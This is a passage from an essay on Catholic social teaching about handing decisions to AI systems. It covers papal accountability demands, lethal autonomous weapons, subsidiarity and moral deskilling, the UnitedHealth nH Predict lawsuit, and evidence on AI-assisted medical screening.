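The papal argument applies even when no larger body takes anything from a smaller one. Suppose a village school writes its own program to decide which pupils to expel, and the parents welcome it. No ministry or company has taken over the school's work, so Pius XI's rule is not broken. But a child can now lose her place without anyone having judged her case, which is wrong according to the papal argument. Conversely, suppose the ministry takes expulsions away from a school that handled them well and gives them to a conscientious panel that hears every child and signs every decision. The ministry has still wronged the school, even though someone answers for each expulsion.

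The difference between the two demands is even clearer in war. Defending a country is the State's own task, and smaller bodies such as families and trade unions have no claim to approve air strikes. In paragraph 183 Leo XIV lists subsidiarity among the principles for judging military technology, but the limits he sets on AI weapons in paragraphs 197 to 200 rely on conscience and responsibility instead. Unlike subsidiarity, which mostly protects people who could do a job themselves, this argument mostly protects the person whose life or prospects depend on the decision.

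### Choosing and deciding

The Minerva Dialogues bring technologists, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers together with Church officials in Rome each year. In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), Francis told them to be "cautious about delegating judgements to algorithms" that process data on a person's makeup and past behaviour. Social prejudice can contaminate such data, he said, and companies often collect it surreptitiously. He added that nobody should use a person's past to deny them the chance to change, and that algorithms must leave room for mercy, forgiveness and, most of all, "the hope that people are able to change".

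Better data would address the contamination but not the point about hope, because even a perfectly accurate record is still a record of the past. But "cautious" is a mild word, and in 2023 Francis was not yet ruling anything out.

Francis went further in June 2024, when he addressed the leaders of the G7. In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), he contrasted AI with a knife. A knife stays under the control of whoever holds it, but an AI system can adapt to its task and make choices independently of a person. Francis called these technical choices among several possibilities, based on fixed criteria or statistical inference. People also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". Deciding requires practical evaluation, and he connected it with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. He concluded that decisions must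 always stay with people, even when they are urgent and dramatic, and that human dignity depends on proper human control over the choices machines make.

Francis's own example was a program that helps judges decide which prisoners may serve their sentences at home. It uses the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Francis said that it may also have access to ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and that an old unpaid parking fine could affect the result. Suppose the program recommends home confinement for everyone with a risk below 20 per cent. Sorting the prisoners is a technical choice, but setting the threshold requires a decision, as does sending home a man at 25 per cent because his wife is ill and he has plainly changed. Francis feared "de facto delegating to a machine the last word concerning a person's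 future". The judge in his example still signs the order, so he evidently did not think a signature was enough to prevent this.

Francis also said that people can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. This is too strong as a claim about prediction. A program that gives a prisoner a 30 per cent risk of reoffending has already allowed for the 70 per cent chance that he will not. But the program cannot decide to trust him, accept the risk of doing so, and face the victim if the trust was misplaced. Francis's point is better as a claim about answering for a decision, and more accurate forecasts do not weaken that claim.

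In his speech to the G7, Pope Francis allowed machines to make choices as long as people made the decisions. He was stricter about killing. He asked the G7 to ban lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine "should ever choose to take the life of a human being", which rules out the choice as well as the decision.

In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's departments quote his distinction and base their account of accountability on it. They argue in paragraph 44 that since full moral causality belongs only to persons, someone has to identify who is responsible for what an AI system does. That is hard when nobody can follow how a neural network reached its result, or when the harm appears only years later. They want human decision-makers to bear ultimate responsibility, with accountability at each stage of the process. Paragraph 45 adds that people set the goals of AI systems but may find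 it harder to keep control as the systems learn more independently. Paragraph 46 extends responsibility from those who develop and manage a system to those who use it and follow its results, who are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". On this view, a doctor who makes a serious mistake by following a diagnostic program is still responsible for it.

### Loans, jobs and public services

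Leo XIV applies these ideas more strictly to some decisions than to others. In paragraph 102 he worries that institutions will fully delegate "important and sensitive decisions" about employment, credit, public services or a person's reputation to automated systems. Repeating Francis's words from 2023, he writes that such systems do not know compassion, mercy or the hope that people can change. In paragraph 103 he objects to giving an algorithm the power to select who is worthy "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment". He argues that this also destroys political responsibility, because exclusion then looks neutral and is difficult to object to. For example, a rejected applicant may find a numerical score harder to dispute than a manager's prejudiced decision.

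In paragraph 104 he rejects the idea that such a system is only a tool that people may use well or badly. If its makers or users exclude people with no possibility of appeal, he writes, they have already introduced criteria that contradict human dignity. In paragraph 105 he writes that accountability requires being able to identify who must account for a decision, justify it and monitor it, and, where necessary, being able to challenge the decision and repair the harm. In paragraph 164 he asks that decisions on credit, hiring and access to services be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight".

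A bank could meet these conditions without having a person make every decision. Suppose its program refuses a loan and gives the applicant the reason, which is two missed payments. She can appeal to an officer who has the power to reverse the refusal, and auditors regularly check refusals for bias. That seems to be all that paragraph 164 requires. The bank would not meet those requirements if the officer could only read her score back to her. Paragraph 102 is a little harder to satisfy, because the program alone decides the case of an applicant who never appeals. There, Leo XIV presents full delegation as a danger but does not forbid it outright.

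### Lethal and other irreversible decisions

In paragraph 198, Leo XIV responds to the idea that "artificial moral agents" could tell right from wrong more consistently than people. He argues that moral judgment is more than calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". He therefore concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

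His premise also applies to lending, because a loan officer's judgment involves conscience and the recognition of a person. If the premise were enough by itself to exclude machines, it would exclude them from banks too, and he does not explain why it doesn't. The most likely reason is that a person can still judge the case after a loan is wrongly refused, but not in time to undo a wrong air strike. A person can exercise conscience on appeal if the decision is reversible, but must otherwise do so beforehand. This would explain why he insists on appeal in paragraph 104 and on contestability in paragraph 164, and why "irreversible" stands next to "lethal" in paragraph 198.

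Paragraph 199 contains three criteria for war. The chain of responsibility must be identifiable and verifiable, and include everyone who designs, trains, authorises and uses the technology. Speed and efficiency must never be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision. Armed forces must identify and protect civilians, since technology that makes it easier to attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral threshold. In paragraph 200 the pope turns these criteria into requirements that he calls non-negotiable. People must be able to reconstruct how a system used in war reached its decisions, so that no one can shift blame onto "the machine". Lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". States need a shared framework to slow the arms race and protect civilians.

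Paragraph 200 excludes "opaque or automated processes", so even a transparent program would not qualify. Each adjective before "human control" also adds something to the requirement. Suppose software gives an officer eighty targets in an hour and she approves them all. Her name is on every strike, so investigators will know whom to ask. But she had 45 seconds per target, which is hardly enough to find out who is in a building, and if she has no idea why the software picked that building, she does not really know what she is approving. *Magnifica humanitas and warfare*, from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), lists the chain of responsibility and human control as separate limits. That seems right, because the chain can show whom to blame for a strike even if nobody made the prior judgment that control requires.

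Much of this continues earlier teaching. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) describes the encyclical as building on the Church's long-held position and on years of appeals about "killer robots". More surprisingly, at the end of paragraph 198, after the prohibition, Leo XIV writes that none of this makes it less important to instil "values and sound judgment" in AI systems, as far as possible. He hopes that such systems will help people listen to their own consciences and will be able to set appropriate boundaries.

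Leo XIV therefore does not object to engineers trying to make machines behave well. He would presumably welcome a targeting program that cannot mark a hospital as a target, but that safeguard would not give the program authority to approve a strike on the barracks next door. The text is consistent with an arrangement in which a machine may stop a person from killing but may never approve a killing, though he does not say so explicitly.

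### The speech of 30 October 2026

The Pope applied these paragraphs outside war in a speech to AI researchers and other experts at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. The Italian text is Leo XIV's *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who attended, reproduces the English of its main points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

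The Pope began by saying that the future of AI is not already fixed. He said people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and, when necessary, reject them. He valued a reliable system that serves people above an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He ended by calling for institutions, above all international ones, that can put known ethical principles into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) led with that call.

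The pope said that machines are tools, not persons, and quoted his own paragraph 99, where he wrote that they have no experiences, no body, and no joy or pain. He warned that giving them rights or even legal personhood, as some people now propose, could obscure human responsibility and leave those who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".

A company is a legal person, but it has directors whom a court can question and usually some assets that it can seize. If an AI system were a legal person with neither, its owner could direct the injured party to the machine and escape liability. That is a good argument against making AI systems liable in place of their owners. It is a weaker argument against giving them rights of a different sort, such as protection from cruelty, since a law against cruelty to animals does not make a dog liable. To argue against those rights, the Pope has to rely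 on his claim that these systems feel nothing.

He then said that "certain decisions must never be delegated". In the English text, his examples are of someone who is "placed on a target list or entered into a border control database" and who may become a mere data point. The Italian has *lista di soggetti sospetti*, a list of suspects, instead of a target list, which suggests policing rather than an air strike. He requires "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of every decision that affects a person's life or freedom or involves force, which covers both cases. He also encouraged the States due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

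The speech covers decisions about freedom, which paragraph 198 of the encyclical does not mention. Its wording is also slightly softer in English. The encyclical requires human "control" of lethal force, while the speech requires "oversight", though the Italian word for this is *controllo*. A border system that flags travellers automatically is under oversight if an officer checks each flag before anyone is detained, even though the machine has made the first selection. Leo XIV has so far extended the demand to every decision about freedom only in a speech, which has less authority than an encyclical.

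### What the United States and China agreed

Three weeks later the governments of the two leading AI powers used similar language. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where they were attending a summit of Pacific economies. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In a report with the same title, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) write that he counted this among the major achievements of the trip. Both reports rely on Bessent's account of the agreement.

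Even taken at face value, the agreement between Trump and Xi is much weaker than what the Pope asks for, because a technician who switches a weapon on in the morning is "involved" in whatever it does that afternoon. It is also unclear what the agreement covers. Bessent spoke of military decisions in general, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes an agreement about major strikes and adds that neither side has explained how it will work. An agreement limited to major strikes would not cover most of the deaths that autonomous weapons might cause.

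The leaders also disagreed sharply about the shared framework that paragraph 200 calls for. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. Still, neither government publicly defended leaving such decisions to machines, which gives the Pope a basis for pressing both to keep people responsible for them.

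### Could a machine be a moral agent?

The papal argument starts from the claim that machines are not moral agents, and a critic who rejects that claim can reject the rest. Such a critic might describe a machine that weighs reasons, explains its judgments, admits mistakes and improves, and ask what else moral agency requires. If the answer is a conscience, and only humans count as having one, the popes seem to have excluded machines by definition.

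The texts offer a theological answer. The Vatican document *Antiqua et Nova* treats intelligence as belonging to the whole person, body and soul, and warns against defining it by the tasks it performs. On this view, a machine could pass every test of moral reasoning and still only be imitating it. This probably settles the matter for a Catholic, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the human mind is itself something a brain computes.

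But the departments also write, in paragraph 32, that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves the future more open than paragraph 39 does. This weaker claim is enough to support a ban that applies now. In paragraph 98 Leo XIV adds that the internal representations and processes of AI systems remain unknown at present. That is a good reason not to let lives depend on these systems having a conscience. It is also an awkward admission, because in the next paragraph he states without qualification that they feel neither joy nor pain.

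The most persuasive part of the argument seems to be about answering for a decision. An officer who orders a wrongful strike can stand trial, lose her rank, try to make amends and ask the victims' family for forgiveness. Deleting a program accomplishes none of this. A secular reader can accept this point without any view about souls, because it concerns how people hold one another responsible. The point would fail if machines could someday suffer punishment and apologize sincerely, leaving only the theological argument. Leo XIV presumably means his requirements to rest on that argument, since he calls them non-negotiable. Governments that have to decide about weapons now can rely on the point about responsibility without the theology.

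### Answering for a machine without deciding each case

Another critic accepts that only people can be responsible, but denies that a person has to decide each case. A parliament that sets a speed limit and a standard fine never meets the drivers, yet people accept that someone is responsible for the fines. A general who sends out an autonomous weapon could likewise be responsible for everything it does, as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for its bites. The Vatican's departments seem almost to concede the point in paragraph 46, where they hold users responsible for the power they have delegated, which would make little sense if delegation always removed responsibility.

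The popes largely accept automation for ordinary decisions. In credit and hiring, Leo XIV wants identifiable people to answer for the system at every stage, but he does not ask that one of them review every application.

The critic's general can accept the blame for a death afterwards, but that does not justify letting a machine decide whom to kill. In paragraph 47 the departments describe responsibility as "responsibility for the care for others", which is more than accounting for results. The general does not meet that standard, because nobody considered before the shot whether this particular person should die. Francis also told the G7 that neither users nor programmers will fully control whether people put advanced AI to good use, so the general may not even know what he has accepted the blame for.

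This reply also rules out some much older weapons. Artillery crews fire at map references, and soldiers who lay a mine do not learn who steps on it. If a killing is permissible only when someone has first recognised the victim as a person, much of twentieth-century warfare was also impermissible. Leo XIV might well accept that, given what he writes about attacking without seeing a face. A government that intends to keep its artillery needs another reason to give up autonomous weapons, such as the difficulty of predicting what they will do.

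The texts also leave it unclear how much of the decision a person has to make. Suppose an officer orders an attack on a column of tanks, and the missile selects the tank. A person made "the decision to use lethal force", in Leo XIV's wording, but in Francis's wording a machine chose whom to kill. Angelus News notes that there is no internationally accepted legal definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which range from supervised systems to ones that no human controls after launch. To agree on a ban, states would first have to decide whether it covered weapons like the missile in this example.

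### Where "irreversible" begins

Outside war, what the prohibition in paragraph 198 covers depends on the word "irreversible", which Leo XIV does not define. The sentence comes in a chapter about war, but his later remarks count against confining it to military decisions. The October speech adds decisions about freedom. In August he had told the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, whose field is public administration, that one serious problem today is that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". Catholic Culture's report of that audience, *Pope applauds institute's attention to AI, warns against entrusting decisions about life*, does not make clear whether he meant decisions about life and death or about the way people live.

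Taken literally, the word covers too much. A person wrongly refused a permit cannot get back the afternoon they spent waiting for it. The word also covers machines that hardly anyone objects to. A fully automatic defibrillator reads a patient's heart rhythm and gives a shock without anyone pressing a button, and waiting for a person to approve it could kill the patient. Doctors have already decided that people in cardiac arrest should get a shock if their heart rhythm calls for it, so under Francis's distinction the device makes a technical choice within that decision. It does not weigh one person's claim against another's or judge what anyone deserves.

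Some decisions outside war are plainly irreversible and do involve such a judgment. A hospital that gives the only available liver to one patient may be letting another die. A State that deports someone to a country where he is in danger may not be able to bring him back. A prison sentence is another example, because a court can release and compensate an innocent man but cannot give him back the years he lost.

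The hard cases lie in between, and most of them are the decisions on credit, jobs and services that Leo XIV treats more leniently. If he is more lenient because a person can still correct these decisions on appeal, the test should be whether an appeal would restore what the applicant lost, and do so in time. Suppose a program wrongly stops a woman's housing benefit. If an official can correct this within two days, it does little harm. If the appeal takes six months, she has lost her flat by the time she wins, and winning does not reverse that loss. By this test, an office should have a person decide before it stops a benefit, unless its appeals are quick enough to let the program act first.

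Hiring is an even harder case. Suppose forty employers use the same screening program, and it rejects a 58-year-old man every time. He could contest any one of the rejections, and no single employer has done anything irreversible. Together they may have ended his working life, though no one at any of the firms decided to do that.

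## The argument that machines can wrongly take over people's own decisions

The papal demand about grave decisions mostly protects the person whom a decision affects. Some Catholic and Christian democratic writers also want to protect the person who used to make the decision. Suppose the reading tutor in the earlier example picks every exercise correctly, its maker meets all of Leo XIV's conditions, and the head teacher answers for the results. Even then, the class teacher no longer decides what each child reads next, although she could do it well. On this view, subsidiarity limits the machine as well as its owner, because a system that decides for a person, a family or a profession takes over a function they can perform.

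The Martens Centre came close to making this argument in May 2026. It warned that as AI systems grow more powerful, so does the temptation to transfer "judgement, coordination and even social trust" from persons and institutions to algorithms. The warning does not mention the algorithms' owners. The think tank fears that citizens who let software recommend what they read, buy and believe will slowly lose the habit of judging for themselves, which democracy needs. It accepts that a society run this way might stay efficient, but concludes that nobody may delegate human judgement where dignity, responsibility or democratic participation is at stake.

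Andrew Mercer, a theologian writing in Front Porch Republic in June, bases his argument on education. People learn to think by studying, reading attentively, keeping silence and talking with others doing the same work. Only the learner and the people nearby can do this, so Mercer places it at the lowest level of society. Technology companies breach subsidiarity when they try to claim this work. He thinks individuals and local groups also breach it when they "willingly unload what should be their own intellectual burdens" onto AI. He therefore proposes treating subsidiarity as an intellectual virtue as well as a rule for institutions.

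Walter Scheirer applies the argument to product design in his August article for the National Catholic Reporter. He suggests that a chatbot could decline to give guidance when users ask it to make decisions about their personal relationships, and that a parent could switch off a system's ability to do a child's homework. The first suggestion is odd by ordinary commercial standards, since the chatbot's advice might be good. It makes sense only if making the decision themselves has value for users apart from getting it right, or if users who stop making decisions get worse at it.

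### Moral deskilling

Scheirer takes the second of these reasons from the book he also cites on marginalised people's influence over AI. The book appears to be *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, a group of about twenty North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists. The term "deskilling" first described what happened to factory workers when managers broke a craft into simple steps. The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended it to moral character in 2015. Moral deskilling is the loss of moral judgement through disuse, as when a manager who has let software rank her staff for ten years no longer knows how to weigh one person's bad year against another's.

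In its chapter on Catholic social teaching, the AI Research Group writes that subsidiarity helps to prevent "both moral and political deskilling" because it gives many people practice in moral and political skills. The passage is about local groups that manage their own needs. A parent who sits on a school board, for example, learns to argue, compromise and live with the result, and a country with many school boards has many such parents. Scheirer reasonably extends this idea to chatbots, but the original sentence describes a benefit of subsidiarity, not a way for a machine to violate it.

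The group recommends that people learn every step of a process before they automate it, so that they know what they are handing over and where the AI could go wrong.

The group's second book, *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds a distinction that supports the defenders of machines. People can keep all their skills and still fall behind as the world they have to manage grows more complicated. The book calls this relative deskilling and argues that AI can help with it. For example, satellites photograph the earth's whole land surface every day. No group of people could look at all the pictures, so a program that picks out the changes worth checking doesn't take over anyone's work.

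### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known evidence on whether people actually lose skills in this way comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

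Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The change was strikingly fast given that the doctors were experienced.

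However, the study had no comparison group of centres that never received the AI, so anything else that changed that winter, such as a heavier workload, could account for part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. The doctors may still have had the skill but looked less hard because they were used to the AI drawing a box around each suspicious spot, and that habit might wear off in a week.

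*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a newer experiment that gives better evidence of cause because it assigned participants at random. Fifty-two software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Those who asked it for explanations tended to score better than those who let it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the more curious people may have been better learners anyway. The experiment measured how well people learned a new skill in a single session, so it does not show whether they would lose a skill they had used for years.

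Finding growths and learning a programming library are technical skills. Neither study tested whether judges who rely on risk scores become worse at recognising that a prisoner has changed, or whether people who ask chatbots about their marriages become worse spouses. Moral deskilling is a plausible inference from technical deskilling, but the colonoscopy figures do not prove it.

Proof that a skill had disappeared would not settle much by itself, either. The AI Research Group points out that metalworking ended the craft of making flint tools, and hardly anyone regrets that. Likewise, if the AI never failed and was always available, how well the Polish doctors performed without it would not matter to their patients. An argument that machines wrong people by deciding for them needs a reason that would hold even in that case.

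### Why acting matters as well as results

In the chapter on community in *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, Finnis derives subsidiarity from a claim about what makes a life go well. He argues that a person's good requires choosing commitments and carrying them out through one's own inventiveness and effort, not just receiving benefits or being in pleasant states. Associations exist to help their members do this, so an association that did everything for its members would defeat its own purpose, even if they got everything they wanted. In a large organisation, most of the people who carry out a decision are far removed from making it, so Finnis concludes that larger associations should not take over what smaller ones can do efficiently.

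In an earlier chapter Finnis discusses Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which could give its users the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. He thinks plugging in for life would be a mistake, because people have reason to want to write the novel and not merely to feel as if they had.

Unlike Nozick's machine, AI can produce real results. Suppose a couple ask a chatbot whether to move to another city for the wife's new job. They follow its excellent advice without discussing it, and they are better off in the new city. But a marriage consists partly in two people making such decisions together. On Finnis's account, the couple lost something by letting the chatbot decide for them, even though its advice was right. It could have helped them decide by setting out what they needed to consider and leaving them to discuss it.

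This argument holds even if the couple are as good at making decisions as they ever were, so it requires no evidence of deskilling. It also holds if the machine makes no mistakes, which means better machines do not weaken it.

The argument has limits, some of which Finnis states himself. He accepts that nobody can take the initiative in everything, but he objects to a life in which someone is never more than a cog in wheels that others turn. A man who lets a program do his accounts and spends the time coaching a football team has probably gained on balance by Finnis's own standard, and choosing to hand over the accounts was itself an act. The argument is therefore stronger against a workplace or a society in which most people decide almost nothing that matters than against any particular machine. It also shows only that people lose one kind of good when something else acts for them, and a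 patient may sensibly accept that loss to get a correct diagnosis.

### Whether a machine can breach the principle

The obvious objection to extending subsidiarity to machines is that Pius XI was writing about people. His prohibition concerns work that passes to "the community" or to a "greater and higher association", and a machine is neither. It has no members, office or claim to authority over anyone, so it is hard to see how it could be higher than the person using it. The AI Research Group's own restatement of the rule also mentions only individuals and groups of people.

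One reply is that the machine is somebody's instrument. A tax office is responsible for what its bailiff seizes, and a company that supplies software is in much the same position. Leo XIV applies subsidiarity in this way when he treats technology companies as a higher level. The AI Research Group gives a useful example. Many small bodies cannot afford to develop their own AI, so a town council or a hospital buys a package designed by a large corporation. The council may still be formally responsible for every decision, but the corporation has already chosen the questions in the software, their order, and the possible answers. In such a case, a larger association has taken over part of a smaller one's work, even though no power was formally transferred.

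This reply requires no change to the 1931 text, and it covers most of the AI that people use. It fails where there is no larger body behind the machine, as with the village school that wrote its own program for expulsions. A father who runs a freely available model on his own computer and lets it decide when his daughter must be home has not lost anything to a company either. If something is wrong in these cases, there must be another reason.

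The other reply holds that the wrong lies in what people lose, whoever or whatever takes it. The father's judgement about his daughter is his to make, and he has stopped making it. Finnis's argument fits this reply well, since someone who never acts misses the good of acting, regardless of who acts instead. Pius XI's own reason for the rule, that social activity should help people and never absorb them, also gives the reply some support.

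But Pius XI called a breach of subsidiarity an injustice, and an injustice normally requires someone to commit it and someone else to suffer it. Nobody took anything from the father, who gave it up himself and could take it back by closing the program. His daughter may have a complaint, because he owes her his attention, but it would be about bad parenting. Mercer's claim in Front Porch Republic that people violate subsidiarity by offloading their own thinking has the same problem. Such laziness may well be a fault, but it is better described as a matter of "virtue", the word he uses, than of "injustice". He has then moved from a rule about how social bodies should treat one another to advice about how to live.

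The instrument reply therefore seems to be the sounder account of subsidiarity. The argument about what people lose is good, but it rests on Finnis's claim about human flourishing and does not need Pius XI. The two kinds of case also call for different responses. A council whose work has been absorbed by a company has a claim against the company, which the State may enforce. If a father has stopped thinking, others can do no more than tell him so, and a State that banned his program in the name of subsidiarity would be taking over a decision that belongs to the family.

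### Calculators and autopilots

An argument against machines taking over what people can do might seem to rule out pocket calculators, since people can do sums. The AI Research Group takes this worry seriously and doubts that any universal rule separates harmless from harmful deskilling. Its members recall that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, feared the effect of writing on the mind, which they take as a sign of how hard such effects are to predict.

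The authors recommend degrees of caution rather than a single rule. People can automate simple, repetitive work, such as tightening a bolt on an assembly line, with little loss, provided that the workers can find other jobs. Mental arithmetic deserves more care. The authors cite a randomised trial in which reading and doing sums improved older people's mental functioning, and they conclude that people should keep calculators but also keep doing some sums. The trial shows that practice helps, but it does not show that calculators have harmed anyone. People should never completely hand over work that gives great scope to judgement, creativity, empathy and practical wisdom, which in the authors' view includes most crafts and professions.

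Aviation is their example of a profession that has protected its skills. They write that automation can handle a whole flight, but pilots typically use the autopilot for the cruise and handle take-offs and landings themselves to stay in practice for emergencies. Even this precaution is not always enough. They mention Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its pilots suddenly had to take control and became disoriented.

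However, pilots are kept in practice for the safety of passengers, and that reason would disappear if aircraft never needed a pilot. Finnis's reason would remain but be much weaker, because a pilot's love of landing aeroplanes gives him no right to practise with two hundred people aboard if a machine lands more safely.

A calculator seems to differ from a system that takes over people's decisions in how much it decides. A calculator adds up a restaurant bill, but the friends still decide whether the one who lost her job should pay her share. An autopilot holds a course to a destination that other people chose. A reading tutor that suggests three suitable books leaves the choice to the teacher. If it decides what a child is ready for and what counts as reading well, it takes over the part of the work that made her a teacher.

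The same kind of machine can take over a person's decision or leave it with them, depending on its design. The AI Research Group uses computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's example of a device that lets hospital patients control their own pain relief. The patient decides when to take a dose, the device prevents an overdose, and the staff can monitor what happens. The device is highly automated, yet its user has more control than a patient who has to ring for a nurse.

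The group objects to self-driving cars, even though by this test they resemble an autopilot, since the passenger still decides where to go. It argues that driving teaches patience, courtesy and care for pedestrians because drivers can do serious harm, and that automation would remove this training in virtue all at once. This is the least convincing part of its case. If self-driving cars turn out to be safer, keeping human drivers for the sake of their moral education would lead to avoidable deaths among pedestrians, who never agreed to that risk.

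### The Lokken lawsuit

An American lawsuit shows how hard it can be to establish whether a machine has taken over a decision. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Minnesota, fractured his leg and ankle in a fall in the spring of 2022. He was insured through Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of the federal health insurance for older Americans. According to Radical Moderate's Guide's *An Algorithm Denied Gene Lokken's Care. Pope Leo Named the Pattern*, his insurer stopped paying after he had spent two and a half weeks in rehabilitation at a nursing facility, although his doctors thought he still needed the care. His family paid up to 14,000 dollars a month for the next year, and he died in care.

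The blog presents as fact that an algorithm called nH Predict made the decision, but whether the program decides anything is the point in dispute. A UnitedHealth subsidiary developed the program, which uses other patients' histories to estimate how much care someone will need.

Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth and the subsidiary, naviHealth, in November 2023. The insurer's documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their claims. The patients allege that nH Predict, which UnitedHealth began using in July 2019, replaced this review. UnitedHealth says the allegation rests on a "faulty premise" because the program does not make coverage decisions. It has given the patients the names of the medical directors who it says reviewed their claims.

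The court has not yet decided who is right. Judge John Tunheim held that federal law overrode several of the patients' claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether the company kept its written promise about who would decide. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of its internal AI review board and of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make care recommendations. It may withhold the program's data, rules and source code. The court expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions to a later stage.

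The court has also not yet approved the case as a class action. The patients' experts on that question had a court deadline of 14 September. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence based on the premiums it files with regulators. When social media posts presented the suit as breaking news in September, Potter (2026) explained in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that it was nearly three years old.

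Those posts also gave the program a "90% error rate", apparently based on the patients' claim that about nine in ten appealed denials were eventually reversed. That would be a bad record, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so it would not follow that nine in ten of all denials were wrong. The court also cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Since both came into use together, this finding cannot show how much of the rise was due to nH Predict. Radical Moderate's Guide, though highly critical of UnitedHealth, says nH Predict may have been right that Lokken did not need rehabilitation, even if a nursing facility may have been the only humane place for him.

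Subsidiarity is harder to apply to this case than it looks, because Lokken's own doctors never had the power to decide what his insurer would pay for, so no algorithm can have taken it from them. If the patients are right, the insurer's physicians lost a decision to their own employer. That would be absorption if a profession counts as an intermediate body with its own judgement, as Pius XI's support for self-governing professions suggests it should. The blog reports that the company wanted patients' stays to come within one per cent of the program's prediction. A physician who has to meet that target has very little left to decide, regardless of who signs the letter.

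The patients' theory of damages comes closer to the argument that people can be wronged by what they lose, regardless of the result. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they say that members overpaid because they bought insurance in which people would review their claims and received something worth less. On that theory, even a member whose claim the program handled correctly has lost money. But the loss depends on the promise in the insurer's documents, so an insurer that had never mentioned physicians would not face this claim, no matter how little its physicians decided.

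## The case for handing decisions to machines that decide better

The patients suing UnitedHealth complain that no physician really decided their claims, but human mistakes also harm people. A tired radiologist overlooks a tumour, or a clerk misreads a payslip and stops a family's rent money. If a machine would have got those cases right, requiring a person to decide causes harm, though usually nobody can name the victims. Another argument for AI, from within Catholic social teaching, is that it can be the help Pius XI wanted larger bodies to give, because it lets a small clinic, parish or town do work that once needed a large institution.

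### The victims of human error

People who favour delegation often begin with driving. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reports their argument that once statistics show autonomous cars are safer than human drivers, people should logically drive far less, if at all. They extend this argument to medicine and disaster prevention, saying that refusing to hand over control is irrational, or even unethical, when AI can demonstrably do better than any person.

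"Unethical" is a strong word, but it is easy to see why they use it. A hospital that insists on human judgement out of respect for human dignity must still answer to the woman whose cancer it missed, because her dignity matters too. Slow decisions can also do harm. A family that waits six weeks for a careful official to approve its housing benefit may be worse off than one that gets a machine's answer the same day.

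Machines can also be more consistent. Two officials with the same file may reach different answers, and the applicant cannot choose which of them handles it. A program with fixed rules treats the same file the same way every time. But it also repeats its mistakes. Clerks' mistakes are more scattered, while a program that misreads one employer's payslips misreads them for everyone who works there. Once somebody notices that fault, however, an engineer can fix it for all of them at once, whereas clerks would have to be corrected individually.

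Some of the best evidence that AI can spare people harm comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each examination in the group without AI, while in the other group the AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

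Screening with AI support found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.031). Both groups had a specificity of 98.5 per cent, so screening with AI support found more cancers without calling back a larger share of healthy women.

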